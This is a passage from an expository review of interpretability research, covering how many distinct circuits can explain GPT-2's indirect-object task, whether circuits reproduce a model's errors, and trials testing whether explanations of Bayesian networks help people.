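The λs are weights chosen by the researchers. The incompleteness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The overlap term adds up the probabilities of keeping edges that an earlier circuit already uses, and divides by the number of edges in the model. To test a circuit, they run it with every other edge set to zero. (They call a circuit that works under these conditions a "sheaf".)

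For IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. The circuits share only 96 (4.1%) of the 2,351 edges that appear in either one. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, half as many, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. On other tasks involving grammar and Python code, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 90% shared between 5% and 11% of their edges.

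Two IOI circuits found without the overlap penalty, from different random starting points, shared 18.5%. This figure is a better guide than the 4.1% to how much the results of two ordinary searches will differ. The 4.1% shows how different two working circuits can be.

Chen and colleagues then repeated each kind of search twenty times:

| Type of search | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in at least one circuit | Edges in all 20 |
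|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 987 | 99.95% | 6,560 | 20 |
| With overlap penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 7,382 | 11 |

They conclude that the searches are not converging on a common core, and most edges in any one of these circuits are indeed optional. But the searches seem to draw on a limited pool of useful edges, with a tiny core that keeps reappearing. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,000 edges, roughly twice as many as the real circuits did. When run alone, the 11 edges common to all the circuits in the second series got more than 90% of IOI sentences right.

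### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues found three edges among those 11 that reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output.

This head is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of any name they attend to. The chain leaves out the connections that determine where the head attends, so the head probably spreads its attention over the whole sentence. The logit of a repeated name would then fall more than that of a name that occurs once, which would be enough to give the right name the higher logit. If so, the three edges solve the task in a way that the intact model doesn't rely on, since this head normally lowers the logit of the right name.

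Chen and colleagues tested whether the three edges were indispensable by removing them from the full model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two, well below the 50% expected from guessing. So no single edge is indispensable, but the model needs at least two of the three. This is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the chain, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why removing a second does so much more damage.

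They also searched again for circuits, this time excluding all three edges. They found none with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find accurate circuits for each order of the names separately. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the core looks indispensable only when researchers treat IOI as a single task. But splitting the task may simply make it easier. If every sentence follows the pattern "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, and a circuit can get it right without detecting which name is repeated.

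### Why there might be so many circuits

Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. There are a huge number of ways to choose the edges, and if there are more possible circuits than noticeably different outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output. If there are many more circuits than outputs, some of these matching pairs will share few of their edges. Small differences between their outputs won't change the answer as long as the top token scores well above the others.

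This makes it plausible that a large model contains many working circuits, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 does. The counting argument shows only that two circuits match each other, and the theorem assumes that they also match the full model. Two circuits are also less likely to match when there are more prompts. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. If each prompt has just two distinguishable outputs, 156 prompts allow 2¹⁵⁶ output patterns. With that many prompts or more, the bound doesn't guarantee that any two circuits match, although many of those patterns may never occur when the prompts are similar.

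In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check the possible explanations directly. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly.

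They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activity. For instance, XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique result either. Just two candidate algorithms yielded 159 ways of matching an algorithm's variables to neurons. In every one, changing the neurons had exactly the effects the algorithm predicted.

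The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. But these networks computed XOR, which has only four possible inputs and so puts few constraints on an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. More demanding tasks may therefore leave fewer explanations, though not necessarily just one. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

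### Possible facts and working parts

A technician can find out which gate explanation is true by testing the gates. But all the edges in both IOI circuits are present every time GPT-2 runs, so no test can show that one of the circuits isn't there. The two circuits are more like the earlier case where A, B and C are all active, and a full explanation has to mention both working routes.

Even this comparison may be too favorable to the IOI circuits. Chen and colleagues say their circuits are all active during normal operation, but the main evidence is that each can do the task when everything else is set to zero. This doesn't show that each one does the task in the intact model.

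The two circuits also don't behave like independent routes. In the gate example, current still flows through B and C after A is removed. Removing the first IOI circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below guessing. Either the second circuit can't work without the 96 shared edges, or other edges left in the model interfere with it. The search's incompleteness penalty favours circuits whose removal has this effect. Neither circuit is a spare for the other, as the backup heads are for the Name Movers.

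### Stricter tests and finer units

One objection to these results is that zero ablation puts a model's components in a state that never occurs in normal use, and may create circuits that work only during the test. The three-edge chain could be one such circuit. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times with each ablation method, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. Of the edges found in at least one run, only 4% appeared in every run with zero ablation, compared with 29% with resample ablation. The ablation method seems to account for much of the variety, but far from all of it.

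The accuracy test is also lenient, because a circuit only has to rank two names correctly. When Chen and colleagues used EdgePruning with a task-specific goal like this, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their edges, compared with 34% when they trained the circuits to match the model's whole output distribution. A stricter test therefore gives more consistent circuits, but it still doesn't narrow them down to one.

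Choosing the smallest circuit would sometimes settle which explanation to keep. But Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't use simplicity to narrow the explanations of their networks to one, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

If a single head does several jobs, finer units, such as the features in an attribution graph, might remove some of the ambiguity, but it is an open question whether they would lead to a unique circuit. Results from small networks are not encouraging, since Méloux and colleagues let a variable in an algorithm correspond to a group of neurons and still found many perfect matches.

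### Different circuits, same algorithm

Circuits that look different may also carry out the same algorithm, just as the hundred trails were all ways of going hiking. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. Given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. The five conditions were four bands of word frequency, from common to rarer words, and a mixed control. Three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

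The circuits varied a lot, but word frequency explained little of the variation. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges unique to each condition to the edges common to all five. Depending on the model, the unique edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much, on average, as in their own, which suggests they were not specialised for the words they were found on. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

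A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer, with a cue in the prompt determining which to follow. Their method correctly detected separate mechanisms in the six models where direct ablation had shown that the rules used different components.

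This is good evidence that these models copy common and rare words in much the same way. It is weaker evidence about the two IOI circuits, because the copying circuits overlapped far more and no penalty pushed them apart. The copying circuits also weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words got 92% of sequences of common words right, but circuits found on common words got only 72% of sequences of rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the common-word circuits being smaller.

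The IOI circuits share 64% of their components, but two random selections of the same sizes would share 54%, because each circuit uses about 70% of the model's components. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the circuits share an algorithm. A more informative test would use prompts on which two possible algorithms give different answers, much as a technician might test a gate whose state would distinguish two diagnoses.

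### What to report

How much the choice of circuit matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that serves that purpose well. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses can't ignore a rival explanation that fits equally well.

Researchers can filter a list of circuits with the first of Yuan and colleagues' rules, which drops any circuit that contains a smaller one at least as faithful. The second rule, which drops any circuit contained in a larger, more faithful one, doesn't work here. The full model contains every circuit and is perfectly faithful to itself, so the rule would drop every circuit that isn't perfectly faithful.

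A report should describe several searches and compare the overlap between their circuits with the overlap expected by chance. It should also give the accuracy of the edges that most circuits share. In the copying study, keeping only the edges found in most of the repeated searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

Researchers should also report the prompts, search algorithm, training goal, ablation method and any overlap penalty they used, and whether the test kept only the chosen edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from the chosen components could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Those extra connections can make an inadequate circuit look faithful and hide differences between circuits.

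For IOI, a short version might read: "Twenty searches from random starts, tested with zero ablation, found circuits averaging 987 edges, each at least 99.7% accurate at ranking the two names. All twenty circuits had 20 edges in common. A pair of circuits shared 18.5% of their edges, or 4.1% when we penalised overlap."

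## Checking the explanation against the model, mistakes included

GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on just under 1% of IOI prompts. A circuit that always picked the right name would do better at the task than the model, but it wouldn't help explain the model's mistakes. This is a serious fault if an explanation has to match what the system does, but a minor one if it only has to make the system's answers understandable. Researchers on expert systems disagreed about which of these goals mattered more.

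### A separate line of explanation

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, complained that most explanations were little more than a trace of the program's detailed steps. These traces suited the engineers who maintained a program better than the people who used it. They proposed using a separate process to construct the explanation. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX. It takes clues about what the expert system did, filters them, and uses a second body of knowledge to build an argument for the conclusion. The argument can leave out steps the program took and include facts it never used.

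Human experts do much the same, according to Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*. They can't remember every detail of how they solved a problem, so they fill the gaps with textbook knowledge, which may be partly why their explanations are good. If a program's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute a simpler one. Wick thought independent explanation could also help the program itself, because independently trying to justify a rule might reveal exceptions to it.

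Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, took the opposite view and put fidelity first on their list of requirements. They wanted the program to generate its explanations directly from the knowledge it used to solve the problem. If a programmer writes the text in advance, there is no guarantee it will stay accurate when the program changes. They also wanted the program to suit its explanations to the user, but by choosing which parts of its own knowledge to present and how to present them.

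Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues describe practical problems with both approaches in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998). The framework that Moore and Paris worked on required developers to write down abstract knowledge about strategy, and few were eager to do so. REX had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. As a compromise, Barzilay and colleagues added a second, simpler representation that the program fills in as it reasons. In their security adviser, the reasoning uses a relation with five parts: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents it, and the damage that would defeat it. The explanation keeps only the defence and the damage it prevents, so it is incomplete, but everything in it comes from the actual run.

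The choice matters most when the program is wrong. Lacave and Díez note that users need explanations partly so they can reject bad advice. A reconstructed explanation may not help them do that, because the explainer starts from the program's conclusion and searches for a convincing way to reach it. If a faulty rule produced the conclusion, the explanation might never mention that rule.

In their earlier review, Lacave and Díez warn that an incorrect argument can lead to a correct solution by accident, so evaluators should check the steps even in cases the program solves. A reconstructed argument could replace the bad steps with good ones and hide the fault until it caused a wrong answer. A study that uses only correct cases, like the INSITE trial in *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*, can't show whether explanations help users catch mistakes.

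### Faithful to the tables

Henrion and Druzdzel's scenarios look like reconstructions, since the algorithm that computes the probabilities doesn't compare stories. But the scenarios get their probabilities from the same tables as the algorithm, and their program, QIQ, also prints the total for what it leaves out. For Harry's sneeze, it gives 0.06 for the less likely scenarios with a cold. Apart from rounding, a reader can add this to the main scenario's 0.47 and recover the network's 0.52. (Factor arguments use the tables too, but only approximate the network's answer.)

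For a Bayesian network, this kind of fidelity is usually enough. Several algorithms compute the same posterior, so a program could switch between them without changing any conclusion. The reasons for a conclusion are in the graph and the tables, so someone debugging the network has to look there.

Elvira, a program for building Bayesian networks, supports this kind of search. *Use of Elvira's explanation facility for debugging probabilistic expert systems* (Lacave, Onisko and Díez, 2006) describes how Elvira's developers used its explanations to debug HEPAR-II, a network for diagnosing liver disorders. The 2002 review lists the HEPAR-II work as explaining the model, not its reasoning.

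Elvira can colour each arrow to show whether its influence is positive, negative or neither. Lacave and Díez say that most arrows in a causal network are positive. If an arrow from a risk factor to a disease shows up as negative, the builder should check the disease's probability table. Elvira can also store several sets of findings and colour the variables whose probabilities rise or fall between them, so a builder can add findings one at a time and see which one moves a diagnosis in the wrong direction.

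A transformer has no tables of this kind. An expert can't check its weights against a medical textbook, so an explanation can only be faithful to the computation itself. "Cross out the name that occurs twice" is a good account of how to do IOI, but it could still be wrong about how GPT-2 does it. Reconstruction is still useful for simplifying an explanation for a particular reader, but only after someone has checked the original explanation against the model.

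### Circuits that correct the model

A model's mistakes are useful for checking an explanation, because a method for doing the task correctly doesn't predict them. In a September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. They ran several circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right. They report "correct agreement", the share of the correctly answered prompts on which a circuit gives the model's answer, and "error agreement", the share of the errors on which it gives the same wrong answer as the model.

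They tested Wang and colleagues' 26 heads and circuits from three automatic searches: ACDC, EdgePruning and EAP-IG. EAP-IG is a version of EAP that estimates each edge's effect from gradients at several points between the altered prompt and the original.

| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation, model right | Mean ablation, model wrong | Resample ablation, model right | Resample ablation, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
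| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| EdgePruning | About 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With mean ablation, every circuit reproduces nearly all of the model's correct choices but fewer than half of its errors. This is true even of EAP-IG's circuit, which keeps about a fifth of the model's edges. The overall agreement rate would not show this difference. The manual circuit agrees with GPT-2 on 98.8% of all prompts, but a rule that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1% and reproduce none of the errors.

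The automatic searches were meant to match the model's whole output distribution, including its wrong answers. But the model got only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts wrong, so dropping the edges that produce errors had little effect on the match. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the ACDC search with half of the total weight on errors. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 ordinary prompts, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct choices. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct examples gave a similar result, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

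### Close calls

The gap may also exist because the two names' logits tend to be almost equal when the model makes an error, so any small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct prompt that had nearly the same margin, which is the difference between the top two candidates' logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors.

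With mean ablation, the manual circuit gave the same answer as the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. If closeness fully explained this difference, the circuit would have changed the model's answer about equally often in both groups. For EAP-IG's circuit, matching reduced the gap from 57 to 40 percentage points. Some gap remained for every IOI circuit and every ablation method.

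The results were more mixed on other tasks. In one, a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function by choosing among 14 possible argument names, and it gets 35% of prompts wrong. With mean ablation, the manual circuit for this task had 77.1% correct agreement and 35.8% error agreement. Resample ablation reduced the gap from 41 to 8 points, but mainly by lowering correct agreement to 47.2%.

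EAP-IG did better on this task. Its circuit reproduced 65.6% of the model's correct choices and 69.4% of its errors with mean ablation, and 66.3% of each with resample ablation. The circuit reproduces correct choices and errors at about the same rate, but its output differs from the model's on about a third of all prompts.

Six further tests used multiple-choice science questions and subtraction problems from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks and scores (Mueller et al., 2025). On the harder science questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its errors. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, so the gap can't be due to errors being rare in those examples.

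Margin matching made more difference for Llama-3.1 8B on the same questions. A circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of all the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 46.7% of those matched to errors. It agreed on 54.9% of the errors, so differences in margin account for the whole gap. On the easier questions, Gemma's circuits with 5%, 10% or 20% of the edges still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching. For subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors had a match, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

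### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for parts missing from the manual IOI circuit, which keeps each head only at particular positions in the sentence, such as the last word. They searched 3,574 ways of adding a head at another position and selected 63 that restored the model's errors without losing many correct choices. They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

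| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| With 63 additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |
| With random additions of the same kind | – | 17.3–41.3% |
| Original with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.4% |

The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 correct choices. Adding a constant bias towards the repeated name also makes any circuit make more mistakes, but it recovered few of the model's particular mistakes. The restored heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

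The improvement also held with resample ablation, where agreement on errors rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct answers rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. But the improvement required a circuit of 89 head-and-position pairs instead of 26. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set when they chose the additions.

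They traced the 137 recovered errors to two effects. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone to someone, and GPT-2 wrongly predicts "Courtney" as the recipient. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object (the bone). This changes the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, and the Name Mover Heads then copy the wrong name. Transferring only this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

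The researchers also replaced the information from the object with what the heads would have read if the word had been "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so a large part of the object's influence passes through these heads. They did not find out what about a word like "bone" causes the error.

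The second effect begins in the first layer, where five heads change how the model represents the correct name. The Name Mover Heads then retrieve that name less, and the Negative Name Mover Heads retrieve it more. Transferring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The counts for the two effects add up to more than 137, so some errors can be produced by either effect alone.

Someone using the original circuit to investigate the Courtney mistake would have no error to trace, because that circuit outputs "Sara". The extended circuit reproduces the mistake and shows that the object word contributed to it, which an engineer can then test.

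### Why one faithfulness score is not enough

The usual score, F, compares the average lead of the right name in the circuit with its average lead in the full model. Zhang and colleagues calculated F with three kinds of ablation. The third, optimal ablation, replaces each omitted component with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

| IOI circuit | F, mean | F, resample | F, optimal |
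|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| EdgePruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

EdgePruning's circuit is the furthest from a perfect score of 1 with mean ablation but the closest with resample ablation. A score of 1.486 means that the circuit favours the right name about one and a half times as strongly as the model does, with both measured relative to the empty circuit.

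Niels and Iván, researchers on an AI safety training programme, point out that the ablation method matters partly because some components have a constant output. Leaving such a component out of a circuit does not harm the score under resample ablation, but may ruin it under zero ablation.

The metric matters as much as the ablation. With resample ablation, EdgePruning's F of 1.002 looks almost perfect, yet the circuit reproduces only 17.6% of the model's errors. F is calculated from averages, so differences on individual prompts can cancel. Suppose that in the full model the right name leads by 4 logits on one prompt and trails by 1 on another, for an average of 1.5. If the right name leads by 2 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second in the circuit, the average is the same. With an empty circuit that scores 0, F is exactly 1, even though the circuit gets the second prompt right and the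 model gets it wrong.

Optimal ablation doesn't fix this. It gave the manual circuit almost 100% correct agreement but only 10.0% error agreement, the lowest of its three results.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures F for circuits that keep ten different shares of a model's edges, from 0.1% to 100%, and calculates two scores from the results. CPR is the area under the curve of F against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area under the curve of |1 − F|, and lower is better. A circuit that outperforms the full model raises CPR but makes CMD worse. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that help with a task, while CMD is suited to finding everything that influences the model's behaviour, including parts that hurt its performance.

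Small circuits barely affect either score. The areas are computed with the actual share of edges on the horizontal axis, and circuits with less than 1% of the edges take up only a hundredth of it. If F were 0 instead of 1 throughout that range, CPR would fall, and CMD would rise, by only about 0.01. The scores also average over right and wrong answers. On the easier science questions, Gemma's CPR of 0.99 and CMD of 0.04 were nearly perfect, although its circuits had the gaps in error agreement described above.

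### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should ask for correct agreement and error agreement separately, measured on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts into the model's successes and failures before testing any circuit, then reporting the number of prompts in each group, the circuit's size and the ablation method. They also recommend testing a range of sizes chosen in advance. When there are more than two possible answers, the report should show how often the circuit gives the right answer when the model is wrong, and how often it makes a different mistake.

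A small gap is not enough by itself, because the gap also shrinks when a circuit gets worse at reproducing correct answers. The auditor should look at both figures under at least two kinds of ablation, and compare errors with correct prompts that have the same margin. The circuit should also outperform a constant bias and random additions of the same size.

These tests are imprecise when the model makes few errors. With 56 errors, as in the subtraction task, an error agreement near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues left out two of the benchmark's tasks because the models made only seven and five mistakes on them. Harder prompts would produce more errors, but results from them might not apply to the original prompts, because Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one version of a task often fails on another.

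A circuit that passes this check may still not show how the model works. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bias for each answer letter to a circuit's output, without changing the circuit itself. On 169 held-out questions, this raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%.

Good scores also don't rule out unnecessary parts. Niels and Iván show that a circuit can pass Wang and colleagues' tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality even if it includes two components that only cancel each other out, as in Hadad and colleagues' toy network.

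Lacave and Díez's warning applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, since a circuit can reach the same wrong answer as the model through different steps. To check the steps, a researcher has to change an intermediate one and see whether the circuit and the full model respond in the same way. If the word "bone" leads the circuit to answer "Courtney", replacing "bone" with "snack" in the prompt should change the full model's answer too.

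## Testing explanations on people

A circuit can reproduce both a model's errors and its successes and still not help an engineer fix the model. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to people and see what they do with it. The survey of physicians in MYCIN's time recorded only what doctors said they wanted, and Pacer and colleagues studied which explanations people prefer. Neither study shows whether people work better with an explanation than without one.

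Trials of explanations have measured whether people like an explanation, whether they feel that they understand it, whether they can answer questions about the system correctly, and whether they accept the system's good advice and reject its bad advice, which is called warranted reliance. These measures are easy to confuse. People may like an explanation, or feel that they understand it, and still answer questions about the system incorrectly. They may also answer correctly and still follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Warranted reliance matters most to someone who has to decide whether to trust a model.

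### Explaining a single update

One of the first trials dealt with a single step of probabilistic reasoning. People often neglect base rates, meaning how common something was before the new evidence. Suppose a test detects 90% of defective gates but gives a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. Gate A has a prior probability of only 1.6% of being defective, so a positive result raises that probability to 13%, but many people would put it at about 90%.

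In the late 1980s, Christopher Elsaesser built a program that explained such calculations in words, and described it in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*. Elsaesser reported that untrained users found the explanations acceptable and that their understanding improved. This is encouraging for explanations of single updates, but in a network users also have to follow several findings along several paths. INSITE's developers tested whether explanations help with that.

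### The INSITE trial

*An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* describes a trial with six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students. Each participant assessed ten written cases, each with a short history and nine monitor readings. They first wrote the possible diagnoses and what they would do next. They then consulted ALARM, the 37-variable patient-monitoring network, and answered the same questions again. For half of the cases they saw only ALARM's probabilities, and for the other half they could also ask INSITE to explain them.

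Suermondt and Cooper designed the comparison carefully. They paired participants by experience and cases by difficulty, split each pair at random, and also randomised the order of the cases. Everyone worked both with and without explanations, so a few unusually good doctors could not produce the result by all landing in one group. This gave 65 case assessments in each condition:

| Result after consulting the computer | Without explanations | With explanations |
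|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 |
| More confident, judged by the category of action | 20 | 24 |
| More confident, judged by an anaesthetist | 19 | 31 |
| Less confident, judged by an anaesthetist | 10 | 4 |
| Rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |
| Rated the presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |

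Explanations seemed to help mainly by stopping people from adding wrong diagnoses. They did much less to make people drop wrong diagnoses they already had. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that an unexplained probability can seem implausible to someone who disagrees with it, and that an explanation makes it credible enough to take into account.

The statistical support for this is weaker than the published p-values make it look. Those values, 0.03 for new wrong diagnoses and 0.01 for a growing wrong share, match a one-sided test, which checks only whether explanations help. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, gives about 0.06 and 0.03.

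The tests also treat the 130 assessments as if 130 different people had made them, but each participant made ten. A person who tends to add speculative diagnoses will probably do so more than once. If two or three people accounted for most of the seven, the result would depend heavily on which cases they happened to see without explanations. A better analysis would allow for differences between participants and between cases.

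The result for confidence depends on how it was measured. Participants chose one of four kinds of action, from continuing to monitor the patient to starting treatment, and by this measure the two conditions hardly differed. The difference of 31 to 19 comes from one anaesthetist's informal judgement of how the participants' planned actions had changed. Its p-value is just under 0.05, even if we treat every assessment as independent.

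Participants more often judged ALARM's model too simple when they had seen explanations, although the model was the same in both conditions. Suermondt and Cooper call this difference significant, but its p-value is 0.10. If the difference is real, it is one of the most useful effects in the trial, because it means explanations can reveal a model's limits. Explanations didn't raise participants' ratings of how helpful the advice was, which were above "somewhat helpful" in 31 assessments with explanations and 35 without.

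The trial's most serious limitation was that Suermondt and Cooper used only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, because they didn't want to mislead anyone. A participant who just trusted the computer more would therefore have made better diagnoses and appeared justifiably confident. The trial can't distinguish such a person from one who used the explanation to check the advice. The first question Suermondt and Cooper left for future work was whether explanations would create false confidence in wrong conclusions or help users reject them.

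### Do people find explanations understandable?

Later studies mostly asked people for their opinions. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of explaining one network about a possible murder. One drew arguments as a tree, another compared scenarios of the crime, a third showed the important evidence in three levels of detail, and the fourth put the most probable explanation into words. Participants also saw the network itself, presented as a fifth explanation.

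Twenty people took part. Eight had never heard of Bayesian networks, and only three said they had basic knowledge of them. The plain network and the scenarios tied as the easiest to understand, with 11 votes each. Eleven people said the network gave the most insight, and four said the scenarios did. The three-level method did worst, with 13 people unable to reach a conclusion from it.

People preferred the plain network to most of the methods meant to explain it, perhaps partly because the explanations introduced terms that themselves needed explaining, such as "levels" and "infinite" strength. Butz and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios also had an advantage, because the murder case came from a paper that developed the scenario method.

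The same group's fuller study, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), again compared four methods by asking people how well they understood them. Later work by the group says the study's main finding was that the networks were easier to interpret than the methods for explaining them. The study didn't test whether people had understood correctly, so someone who confidently named the wrong culprit would have counted in an explanation's favour. Butz's *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (2024) says the study measured whether users indicated that they understood, whether or not they had any actual causal understanding.

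The results also apply less directly to medicine because the study used a murder case. Butz had wanted to improve explanations for doctors, but few doctors were available during the pandemic, so the researchers chose a story that anyone could follow. Scenarios may suit a detective story better than a diagnosis.

People do seem to think in scenarios, though. Participants in the 2021 study mentioned them 13 times, and not only when discussing the scenario method. Henrion and Druzdzel's participants similarly made up stories about Harry's sneezing. In *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, Tesic and Hahn asked human experts to explain a network's inferences. The experts' answers exposed limitations in the existing algorithms and gave specific targets for new ones. Asking experts is a good way to find out what an explanation might contain, but experts can give explanations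 that don't help their listeners, so the results still need testing on users.

### What people find useful

Program designers often assume that an explanation is better if it has fewer steps. BANTER, for instance, chooses the shorter of two equally strong paths. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues tested this assumption in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks* (2024), using counterfactuals, which describe how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. In one question, participants imagined having heartburn and chose between "You had less stomach acid" and "You ate a banana" as the change that would have prevented it. Stomach acid is the direct cause, while eating a banana acts through a longer chain but is something a person can choose to do.

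The 49 people with valid questionnaires each answered 13 such questions, about heartburn, a car accident and a loan. They chose the option they could more easily act on in 402 of 637 answers. Shorter chains had no overall advantage. Participants preferred longer chains for the accident and shorter ones for the loan, so a fixed rule about length would have been wrong for one of those two topics.

This finding is about what people want to know, which may not be how the system works. "Eat a banana" is useful advice, but it tells the user little about the network, which the participants never saw. For circuits, the equivalent might be an explanation that names a component an engineer can edit. Engineers would probably like it, but it could still leave out the component that causes the problem.

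### Ratings of factor arguments

Sevilla and colleagues tested their factor arguments, which trace the paths from the evidence to the conclusion, on the ASIA network of chest diseases. The 25 participants were computer scientists and engineers from the researchers' professional network, not medical users. Each person saw two of three scenarios and rated factor arguments and two alternatives from 1 to 5. The simplest method stated only how the probability had changed, with pictures of the network before and after. The other alternative divided the evidence into findings that supported the change and findings that did not.

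| Method | Easy to follow | Helped me understand how and why | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the change | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Supporting and non-supporting evidence | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

Factor arguments clearly did best on perceived understanding and preference. They were not significantly easier to follow than the plain statement, which is short and gives no explanation. Among the combinations offered, the most popular was factor arguments with the plain statement. Readers apparently wanted to see the overall change as well as the steps.

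The significance tests have the same fault as the INSITE trial's, because most participants cast two votes. Sevilla and colleagues also dropped four people who had rushed through a page or whose comments showed that they had misunderstood the task. This is common practice, but it is awkward in a study of how understandable an explanation is, because the people it confuses are part of the result.

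In 2025, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín took factor arguments to a wider audience in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*. They recruited 124 people online, all with at least a technical or community college education, and taught them the basics of Bayesian networks. In a five-question quiz afterwards, only 65% could pick out an example of a node, and about 15% failed to say that an abnormal X-ray could change the probability of its causes.

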